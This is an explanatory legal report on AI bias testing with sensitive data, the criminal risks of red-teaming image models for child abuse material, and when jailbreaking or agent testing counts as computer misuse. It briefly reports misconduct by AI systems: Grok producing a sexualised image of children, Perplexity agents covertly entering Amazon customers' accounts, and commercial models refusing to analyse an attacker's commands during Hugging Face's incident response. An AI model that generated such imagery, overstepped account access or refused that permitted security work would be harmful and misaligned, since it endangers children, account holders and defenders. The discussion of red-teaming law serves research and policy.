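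None of these factors mentions ethnic origin. To find out whether they predict it, a tester has to collect data on the students' ethnic origin and check the factors both separately and in combination, since factors that reveal nothing separately may reveal it together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise treats removing sensitive attributes as an ineffective answer to bias.

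### How far estimates can replace real labels

The Dutch auditors had no data on ethnic origin, so they first tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect. Van Bekkum considers such a test useful only for a first impression. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would not have helped much, because they describe the general population rather than the students who receive grants. The national statistics office later gave the auditors aggregated figures on the students' own migration background. These showed that the agency had selected students with a non-European background more often, and the agency never needed a list of individual students' origins.

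Most companies cannot get such help, but they can estimate ethnic origin from surnames and addresses, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has done to look for discrimination in lending. Errors in these estimates usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the employer's method correctly identifies 70% of minority applicants but misclassifies 10% of majority applicants as minority. It then classes 220 applicants as minority, of whom only 140 are.

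If the errors are unrelated to the model's choices, the measured gap is:

measured gap = (*m* − *k*) × true gap

Here *m* is the share of the estimated minority who are actually minority members, and *k* is the same share among everyone else. In the example, *m* is 64% and *k* is 8%, so the true gap of 10 points appears as 5.6 points. An employer that knew *m* and *k* could correct for this, but working them out would require real labels for at least some applicants. Errors in the estimate may also be related to the model's choices. If the model marks down certain postcodes and the estimate relies on the same postcodes, the measured gap can be too large.

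The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation is special category data. Testers who guess someone's ethnic origin are therefore likely to need the same legal exception as those who ask for it, even when the guess is wrong.

Testers can avoid using any personal data by giving a model invented CVs that are identical except for the name. This shows whether the name changes the model's output, but not how the model's other criteria affect real applicants.

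### Why the usual exceptions rarely fit

EU equality directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds: age, gender, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Data on the last four is special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. An employer can therefore test for bias against women or older applicants with only an ordinary legal basis, but also needs an Article 9 exception to test for bias against Muslims or disabled people.

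According to van Bekkum, explicit consent is the only exception in the GDPR itself that sometimes suits bias testing. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when a job applicant fears that refusing will count against them. If minority applicants who expect unfair treatment are the least willing to state their origin, the test will also miss some of the people it is meant to protect.

The other plausible exceptions depend on EU or national legislation, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in the EU that allowed using sensitive data to correct AI systems. The United Kingdom has had a comparable law since 2018. It lets organisations use data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about particular people. People can also demand in writing that an organisation stop using their data.

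### The 2024 exception and its limits

The AI Act addressed this gap through Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, which allows the use of special category data under a law that serves a substantial public interest, if the law is proportionate, respects the essence of data protection and contains suitable safeguards. Article 10(5) of the Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and migration.

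Van Bekkum welcomed the exception as one of the first attempts by any legislator to balance data protection against equality in this field, but found three limits to its usefulness:

- Only developers could use it, although discrimination often depends on how and where another organisation uses the system. A hiring tool built in Greece may work differently for applicants in the Netherlands.
- It covered bias in the data used to train, validate and test a system, and not bias that comes from the algorithm or its users.
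- The Act did not specify which biases developers had to look for or how to correct them.

The exception did not cover the Dutch dating app Breeze, because dating apps are not high-risk systems under the Act. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the company was allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Breeze recommended people partly on the basis of likes from similar users, so any tendency to overlook ethnic minorities could reinforce itself. But the Act did not permit the company to collect the data it needed to measure the problem.

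According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), this meant developers of AI agents had to either give up testing with sensitive data or argue that their own product was high-risk, a label that brings many other duties. However, Article 10(5) never applied, because legislators replaced it six days before its start date of 2 August 2026.

### The wider exception of 2026

The European Commission proposed the replacement, Article 4a, in November 2025. Its draft opened the exception to all developers and deployers. It also lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for others.

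The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a wider exception in principle. They reasoned that using sensitive data creates risks for the people in the test, but a biased system may harm more people once it is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that could do serious harm. They objected to the wording, and the table compares their main requests with the final text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

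| Request in the joint opinion | Final text |
|---|---|
| Restore the test of strict necessity for everyone | Included |
| For the newly covered cases, allow only tests for bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination | Included |
| Give examples of other systems that justify the exception | One example: tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
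| Make clear whether the newly covered organisations have a duty to test | They have none |
| Limit the exception for other systems to "sufficiently serious" risks | Not included as a separate test |

The final text therefore follows most of the advice. It leaves out the requirement of a serious risk, but a company would still struggle to show that a trivial bias made it strictly necessary to use health data.

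Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. The amendment says this only in paragraph 2 of Article 4a, which covers deployers and the developers of systems that are not high-risk. Article 10(2) will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These developers may use Article 4a now to prepare.

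### What the conditions require of engineers

Every organisation covered by Article 4a must meet the same six conditions, as well as the general requirements of strict necessity and appropriate safeguards.

| Condition | What an engineer has to do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. | Try such data first and record where the results fall short. |
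| (b) Technical limits prevent re-use, and state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data. | Store the group labels under codes, apart from names, and block every use except the bias work. |
| (c) Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access. | Give access to named staff and log each time they use it. |
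| (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them. | Run the test in-house and share only results such as selection rates. |
| (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. | Set a deletion date before collecting anything, and include backups and copies. |
| (f) The organisation's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not suffice. | Write down the suspected bias, the groups and the rejected alternatives. |

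*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these conditions into checklist questions for developers of hiring systems. One is whether the logs record every access, so that the developer can detect unauthorised viewing. Another is whether a written procedure specifies when and how to delete the data.

Strict necessity also limits how many people a test may cover. Van Bekkum infers from the Court of Justice's case law that developers have to define their purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works. In many cases a sample will do. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, a random sample needs about this many applicants:

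*N* ≈ 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*)/*w* + *b*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *w*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the selection rates of the two groups, and *w* is the first group's share of the applicants. With the figures from the hiring example, the employer needs about 580 applicants. If the rates were 20% and 18%, it would need about 18,000. An employer with 100,000 applicants could therefore not justify asking all of them about their religion to find a ten-point gap, but could justify a fairly large sample if a two-point gap mattered.

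### What remains uncertain

Article 4a clearly helps organisations that had no exception before. Breeze could now collect data on its users' ethnic origin for a bias test, and so could an authority that uses software to score licence applications. An employer can check a hiring tool on its own applicants without waiting for the developer. The article does not help with safety tests unrelated to bias. A developer could use it to find out whether a chatbot gives worse advice on depression to members of a religious minority, but not to find out whether the advice is dangerous for everyone.

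The newly covered companies still need one of the GDPR's six legal bases. Recital 9 of the new regulation calls Article 4a a "legal basis", but the article provides an exception to the Article 9 ban. For high-risk systems, van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible basis, because the AI Act requires their developers to look for bias. That argument is weaker until the duty applies. Companies that will never have the duty cannot use it and will probably have to rely on legitimate interest. If many members of one group then object, the remaining sample may no longer be representative.

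The article's scope is also odd. Paragraph 1 still ties developers of high-risk systems to Article 10(2), which concerns datasets, while paragraph 2 does not mention datasets. Read literally, the article lets the developer of a dating app look for bias in the whole system but lets the developer of a hiring tool look only in the datasets. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and the hiring tool's developer could argue that running the model on a test dataset is part of examining the dataset.

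It is unclear whether the ban on access by other parties applies to an auditor working on the company's instructions, even though an outside audit is more credible than a company's test of its own product. Van Bekkum thinks that a developer may receive data from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a statistics office, but may not build a platform for sharing them. Employers and developers also cannot pass applicants' data to each other under this exception. The employer can tell the developer that the tool selected 22% of one group and 12% of another, but the developer then has to find the cause without seeing the individual cases.

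The deletion rule makes repeated tests harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the rule assumes a brief test, after which the data is deleted, whereas agents need continuing checks. Van Bekkum read the 2024 text as a deliberate choice against permanent monitoring, because a company that monitored bias continuously would never have to delete anything. The new article keeps the deletion rule. A developer that updates its model every month may therefore have to collect a new sample each time or justify keeping the data across several versions.

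Engineers also have to decide what to record. The Court of Justice has held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin, and van Bekkum found no established practice on whether people should state their own origin or testers should apply fixed categories. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that leaving such legal judgments to developers may produce inconsistent results and weaken data protection. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines that will cover bias detection, and they could adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

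### Collection and correction in the United States

American employers may generally ask applicants about their race for monitoring purposes, and many invite them to answer voluntarily. But employers usually may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer, and lenders generally may not ask about race or religion, with exceptions such as mortgages. Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools have needed a yearly independent bias audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

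In the hiring example, the minority's selection rate is 55% of the majority's. Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer could close the gap by lowering the pass mark for minority applicants, but a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs based on race, religion or sex. EU equality law also limits automatic preference for one group, and Article 4a does not change those limits.

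The US Supreme Court made it riskier to correct bias in 2009. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The court held that this was itself racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. A company that finds a gap between groups in its model's results can thus face claims from one group if it keeps the model and from another if it changes the results.

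Federal enforcement against neutral practices with unequal effects has also weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. Workers can still sue, however. A company may therefore prefer not to test at all, because the results could become evidence against it.

The court in the New Haven case left employers more freedom before anyone takes a test, when they may consider how to design it to be fair to all groups. By analogy, a developer that finds a postcode acting as a proxy for race takes less legal risk by removing the postcode before release than by rescoring applicants afterwards.

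## May testers make a model produce material that is a crime to possess?

Testers generally may not deliberately make a model produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to test its safeguards. The UK Parliament has approved an exemption for authorised testers, but ministers do not appear to have issued the rules that would create it. The EU leaves the question largely to each member state's criminal law, and US federal law has no exemption for developers. Most testers therefore rely on indirect tests, which can miss serious failures.

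### Why a successful test can be a crime

The obvious way to find out whether users could get CSAM from an image model is to try to generate it. If the safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image on a company computer and may have committed the same offence as the users the test was meant to stop. A good motive is often no defence, because these offences generally require only that a person knowingly made or possessed the image. Even if the model refuses, the request could count as an attempt.

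Not testing also carries a legal risk. Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026) find in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that developers, researchers and company representatives can face criminal liability when users create CSAM with their models. They add that targeted measures can reduce this risk, but a developer that cannot test its measures has little evidence that they work.

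Larger tests are likely to produce more illegal images. If a model produces one once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it happen, and those attempts would produce three illegal images on average. The tester could stop at the first image, but would then know only roughly how often the model fails, and would need more attempts to check whether a fix worked.

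### What the EU prohibits

The EU's ban on AI systems that produce CSAM has made this evidence more important. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The ban is in Regulation 2026/1744, in which the European Union also widened the exception for bias testing. It applies to a developer in two cases:

- The developer intends the system to produce such material.
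- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The regulation does not require developers to try to produce CSAM, but the word "demonstrably" suggests they must do more than describe their filters. Developers must also correct failures they observe or others report.

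The regulation also covers non-consensual intimate images. Developers can lawfully test whether a model produces these by using pictures of an adult who has agreed to the test or of an adult who does not exist. Neither option is available for CSAM, because a child cannot validly consent and EU law also covers realistic images of children who do not exist.

### How far the EU exception protects testers

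The ban on CSAM does not apply where "a 'without right' defence applies under national law". This phrase comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish people who make or possess such material "without right". Recital 13 of the new regulation gives examples of conduct that the exception covers, including legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to assess whether a system complies with the ban.

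A developer in a member state whose criminal law does not mention testing might try to rely on recital 13, which would help somewhat against a fine under the AI Act. The Act already exempts most tests before release, and its ban on using a system applies only to those who use it for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. A tester of a product already on the market could cite the recital to argue that the purpose was to check compliance.

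The recital offers much less protection against prosecution. The EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. The binding text here refers to national law, and recital 15 adds that the ban does not prevent prosecution under other laws. The 2011 directive does not help much either. Its recitals explain that "without right" allows member states to provide a defence for material with a scientific or similar purpose, but the recitals do not require one.

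A defence lawyer could still cite recital 13 as evidence that EU legislators consider such testing legitimate. That might persuade a prosecutor to drop a case or a judge to interpret an ambiguous statute in the defendant's favour. But the recital would be a poor reason for a company to begin testing, because its employees would learn whether the argument worked only after police had started investigating.

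Some national laws offer more protection. Germany, for example, exempts people who possess CSAM solely to perform official or professional duties, or tasks under an agreement with a competent state body. A company could argue that its safety staff have such a professional duty, but an agreement with the authorities would be much safer. Recital 13 is also limited to checking compliance with the ban, so it fits a developer's product test better than a university study of why safeguards fail.

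### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

Someone in the UK who generates a realistic indecent image of a child "makes" a pseudo-photograph under the Protection of Children Act 1978, an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing such an image, but not to making one. The defences for making one are narrower and apply, for example, where it was necessary to prevent or investigate crime. The Online Safety Act 2023 added a defence for Ofcom, the communications regulator.

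A company could argue that its tests prevent crime, but it would have to prove this in court. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concluded that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for child sexual abuse material or faced significant legal risk if they did, and that they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The tests must examine whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used that way. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

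The two sections protect no one until the government makes regulations and both houses of Parliament approve them. The government does not appear to have made any as of early December 2026. Until it does, a company that starts testing because Parliament has passed the Act has no new defence.

The UK government's November 2025 press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to the memorandum, ministers could also authorise their own officials. Every tester, including a developer, needs an authorisation. The legal position of a university laboratory or start-up without one would not change.

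The defence could cover more than images of child abuse. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government had extended an earlier proposal to include extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming children. Testers of text models may therefore need authorisation too.

The Act also makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But a researcher who obtained such a model to study it would possess it, so the new testing defence can also cover this offence.

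Much depends on conditions that the government has yet to publish. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that a minister promised the House of Lords strict oversight and mandatory safeguards. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), a group of experts is to help protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers who may find the work distressing. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The Act does not require any developer to test its models.

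### Legal risks for testers in the United States

US federal law punishes possession of computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real child abuse or that show an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of child abuse even if the child does not exist. Neither has an exception for safety testing.

People who possess fewer than three such images have a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This narrow defence might protect a tester who produced one image by accident, but it is of little use for a planned test. In the example of 30,000 attempts, the tester would have about a 58% chance of producing at least three illegal images. The defence also applies only to possession, so a tester who sent an image to a colleague for a second opinion could face a different charge.

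In October 2026, a US federal appeals court held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment, which guarantees freedom of speech, allows a person to keep AI-generated abuse images at home if the images show no real person and never leave the house. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, describes the ruling as deliberately narrow and notes that the judge invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents behind it. The ruling gives little help to a company whose staff create such images on office servers and share them for review.

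In July 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, and her co-authors recommended a federal safe harbour, a law that would protect companies from prosecution while they test their models for CSAM. In Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), she said that red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits.

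In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok generated and shared a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* quotes a post from Grok's account acknowledging a failure of safeguards. According to Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn then argued in the New York Times that the law deters companies from testing because it does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Newser reported that she called for immediate hearings in Congress.

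Companies test too little partly because of the legal risk, but a company may also want to release a model quickly or save money. A safe harbour would not change those motives, though it would remove the legal risk as a respectable excuse for testing too little.

No bill to protect testers appears to be pending in Congress. Two bills on related problems show how narrowly legislators have acted:

- The Safe Cloud Storage Act, summarised by BillTrack50 (2025), would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for the police. The Senate has passed it.
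- A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim aims to remove CSAM from AI training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*.

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its CSAM law, but a state cannot protect testers from federal prosecution.

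### What testers do instead

Some companies test for these failures. Meta, Microsoft and others committed in 2024 to principles that include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM, and Anthropic told Mithani that its experts test for child sexual exploitation material. Few companies describe their methods, perhaps because a detailed account could be used as evidence against them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company's tests are thorough.

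*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, a guide from the industry association Tech Coalition, recommends testing before release and after significant changes, but acknowledges that the law limits what testers may generate. The table shows the main substitutes for a direct test.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | The model has not learned from known abuse images. | The model may combine lawful things it has learned into an illegal image. |
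| Testing lawful concepts separately | The model has the abilities it would need to produce CSAM. | The safeguards may or may not stop it from combining them. |
| Stopping the test before the model creates an image | The service refuses prohibited requests. | A filter on finished images may fail, or may catch what the first check missed. |
| Testing with lawful images of adults | A general ban on sexual content works. | The filter may fail to recognise abuse images that look different. |

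Cleaning the data is worthwhile in any case, because offenders often use models trained on images of real abuse, but it has limits as a safeguard. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results to Mithani in which her team automatically removed about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. Removing 94% of 10 million pictures of children would leave 600,000. A developer could try to remove them all, but the model would then be less useful for family photographs or schoolbooks, and Redmiles's research suggests that even this might not be enough.

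Testing lawful concepts separately relies on Thorn's rule of thumb that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can also depict child abuse. The rule is a sensible warning, but many general image models would fail a test based on it, so the test does not distinguish a well-protected service from a careless one. The test also does not show whether a developer complies with the EU ban, because Recital 12 allows models with broad technical abilities and compliance depends on the developer's safeguards.

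Companies can also ask an authorised organisation for help. According to Mithani, the US government has authorised only one group to handle CSAM, the clearing house NCMEC. Thorn's engineers have to wait for partners who are legally allowed to store and review such material to tell them how well their detection models work. This slows repairs, and a developer that updates its image model every few weeks might get its results after it has replaced the version tested.

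### Choosing between a defence, a licence and prosecutors' discretion

Legislators can protect testers in three ways. The UK's plan combines two of them, a licence and a legal defence, and only licensed testers could use the defence.

| Design | When testers know they are protected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A defence in the criminal statute | Often only after a court accepts it | Offenders may pretend to be testers. |
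| A licence from the government | Before the test | People without a licence remain exposed. |
| A prosecutor's promise not to bring charges | Before the test, while the promise lasts | A later government can withdraw it. |

A general defence would protect the most people, including academics who test models without the developer's help. But someone with a private collection of the material could claim to be doing research. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting protection to a company's employees and contractors. This would make false claims harder, but it would also exclude independent researchers, who have the least reason to hide a company's failures.

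The US Justice Department could act fastest, because it would not need a new statute. Pfefferkorn proposes that the department publish a letter promising not to prosecute responsible testers, similar to its 2022 policy on good-faith security research. The letter would not bind state prosecutors. Federal law also sets no time limit for prosecuting many of these offences, so a tester would depend on every later administration keeping the promise. A court might protect someone who had relied on an official assurance, but few employees would want to risk prosecution to find out.

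Licensing is the best of the three options for tests that deliberately produce CSAM. Few people need to do this work, and the government can vet them and require secure storage, deletion and psychological support. The UK memorandum recognises that slow authorisation could leave gaps in testing, so ministers would need to approve new testers quickly. They should also license some independent testers, because developers would otherwise control most of the evidence about their own products.

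A licence does not help the many testers who are not looking for illegal material. A team that checks a model for violent or sexual content may produce an illegal image by accident, and it needs a clear rule for what to do next. The American defence for possessing fewer than three images is a reasonable starting point. Legislators could extend it to images produced accidentally in safety tests, provided that the tester stops, reports the image and does not keep a copy.

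Developers that work in several countries would still have to keep such tests separate, because a British licence would not protect an engineer who opened the resulting images in California. The British team could send colleagues abroad the failure rate and a description of the faulty safeguard, but those colleagues would have to repair the model without seeing the images.

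## When does safety testing count as computer misuse?

A safety test is computer misuse if the tester intentionally enters a computer, or part of one, without authorisation. In the United States, outsiders who only type prompts into a chatbot through their own accounts probably do not commit computer misuse, even if the developer's terms ban those prompts. A developer whose AI agent breaks into a real website during a test may not be guilty of the main offences, because no person intended the break-in. But a developer that deliberately enters a stranger's computer to disable a dangerous AI system usually commits a crime, however good its reasons are.

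### When breaking the terms of use becomes unauthorised access

To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher has to try to get the explanation. Developers' terms usually forbid such "jailbreaking", or using prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. If breaking the terms removed the researcher's authorisation, the test could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

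The US Supreme Court made that unlikely in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had the right to use the database and his purpose did not matter. On this reading, a user either has access to a given part of a computer or does not. The majority feared that a broader reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer.

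A researcher with an ordinary account has the right to send prompts and read the answers, so a forbidden prompt resembles the sergeant's forbidden search. That changes if the prompt makes the model open another customer's files or run commands on the developer's servers, because the account never gave access to either. The Court left open whether a contract can restrict access or only a technical barrier can, so a developer could argue that its terms withdraw access from anyone who attacks the model.

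Researchers face a greater legal risk if they continue testing after a developer has banned them. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. A researcher who loses an account and opens another under a different name is in a similar position. But according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, an appeals court found on 5 August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents acted on behalf of human users, so the ruling may not help a researcher whose own account the developer has closed.

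Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. This policy may not cover many safety tests, because they look for problems that are not security flaws in the usual sense, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to suicidal users. The policy also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), an analysis by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who report security flaws. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing.

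A developer could instead sue for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms, partly because copyright does not protect most of what the developers license. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. For most researchers, losing the account is a more realistic threat than a lawsuit.

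### The separate risk under copyright law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A developer could argue that its model's safeguards are technical measures of this kind and that a jailbreak circumvents them. A researcher can break this rule without copying anything, and the risk remains even if the researcher has the right to use the account. Copyright owners can sue, and wilful circumvention for commercial gain is a crime.

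The argument that bypassing a model's safeguards violates Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act is doubtful, because a safeguard that makes a model refuse a request controls what the model writes rather than access to a copyrighted work. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. It found that researchers' difficulties came mostly from developers' control over their platforms, not from Section 1201. That reasoning helps researchers but does not bind a court. An existing exemption for good-faith security research protects researchers from liability under Section 1201 but not under other laws.

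### British, European and Canadian law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no general defence for research. A prompt sent through one's own account is hard to describe as unauthorised access, but a court could decide that the developer consents only to normal use. In 2006 the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive emails does not cover emails meant to disrupt its system. The defendant, a teenager, had sent his former employer about five million emails. A prompt that produces forbidden text does not disrupt the system, so the case is more relevant to tests that try to overload or crash a model.

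In January 2025 the British government opposed an amendment that would have created a legal defence for researchers, partly because it thought criminals might exploit it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits. No such defence appears to be in force yet. If Parliament limits the defence to security vulnerabilities, it may not cover the safety tests that the American policy also leaves out.

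The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish unauthorised access that breaches a security measure. A recital adds that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. In December 2025, Portugal exempted good-faith security research from punishment under set conditions. Canada's main offence covers only people who act "fraudulently and without colour of right", which gives an honest researcher a better defence than British law does.

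### The proposal for a safe harbour

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty themselves, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed. They studied the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found several obstacles to independent testing:

- They knew of researchers who had lost accounts during public-interest work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an account used to study whether its image generator plagiarised existing works.
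- Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and only three companies appeared to have an appeals process.
- Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts.
- Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Researchers responded by choosing less sensitive topics or by sharing results only with close contacts. Many tested Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. This part of the evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people the risks deterred altogether. It is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

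The proposal has a legal half and a technical half. In the legal half, a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. It declares their work authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under Section 1201 and waives any terms that would forbid the research. In return, researchers report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report the problem and delete their copies. The developer cannot be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

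The technical half protects researchers' accounts, because a promise not to sue is little help to a researcher who can no longer log in. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys, and would be responsible for any misuse of those keys. Alternatively, developers could set up a transparent appeals process to restore researchers' accounts suspended by mistake.

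Longpre and colleagues concede that a company's promise covers civil claims but not crimes, so only governments can protect testers whose work might produce illegal images, for example. They also recognise that developers may find it hard to tell researchers from malicious users, and that a company could choose a few friendly partners and exclude its critics.

They argue that a safe harbour would not encourage misuse, because people would have to justify their conduct afterwards. This argument works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans. Someone who poses as a researcher and obtains instructions for a biological weapon still has them after the developer discovers the deception. For the most dangerous subjects, approval in advance is therefore better than an appeal afterwards.

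OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later began paying for new jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests, and that Cohere allows adversarial attacks if researchers disclose the flaws properly, but makes no explicit legal promise. It also found that no major developer offered researchers comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

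Klyman and colleagues want legislators to require safe harbours if companies do not offer them voluntarily. The EU has come closest to this with its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet set conditions. But the code is voluntary, and the promise appears in a measure about evaluators the developer has given access to, so it may not protect a researcher who tests a model uninvited.

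### How state AI laws define a cyberattack

Researchers also use AI models to test other systems, and some worry about new state laws. The disclose.io analysis covers ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states, four of which had become law by August 2026. It criticizes most of the bills' definitions of a cyberattack for not distinguishing an attacker from a tester with permission.

| Definition | Where it appears | Is an authorised test outside it? |
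|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | Pending bills in Michigan and Illinois | Not clearly, because the wording does not mention authorisation. |
| A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Laws in California, Illinois and New York | Yes if a person directs the test, but perhaps not if an AI agent scans a system alone. |
| Access without authorisation, or beyond it, that impairs data or a system | Law in Connecticut | Yes |

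These measures require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and they impose no liability on researchers. They count an attack as catastrophic only if it causes more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test causes.

The fear is that a developer that has to document how it reduces the risk of cyberattacks may block any request that looks like hacking, because it cannot see whether the user has permission. Such filters have already caused problems for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When it investigated a break-in in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its staff used a model they could run themselves.

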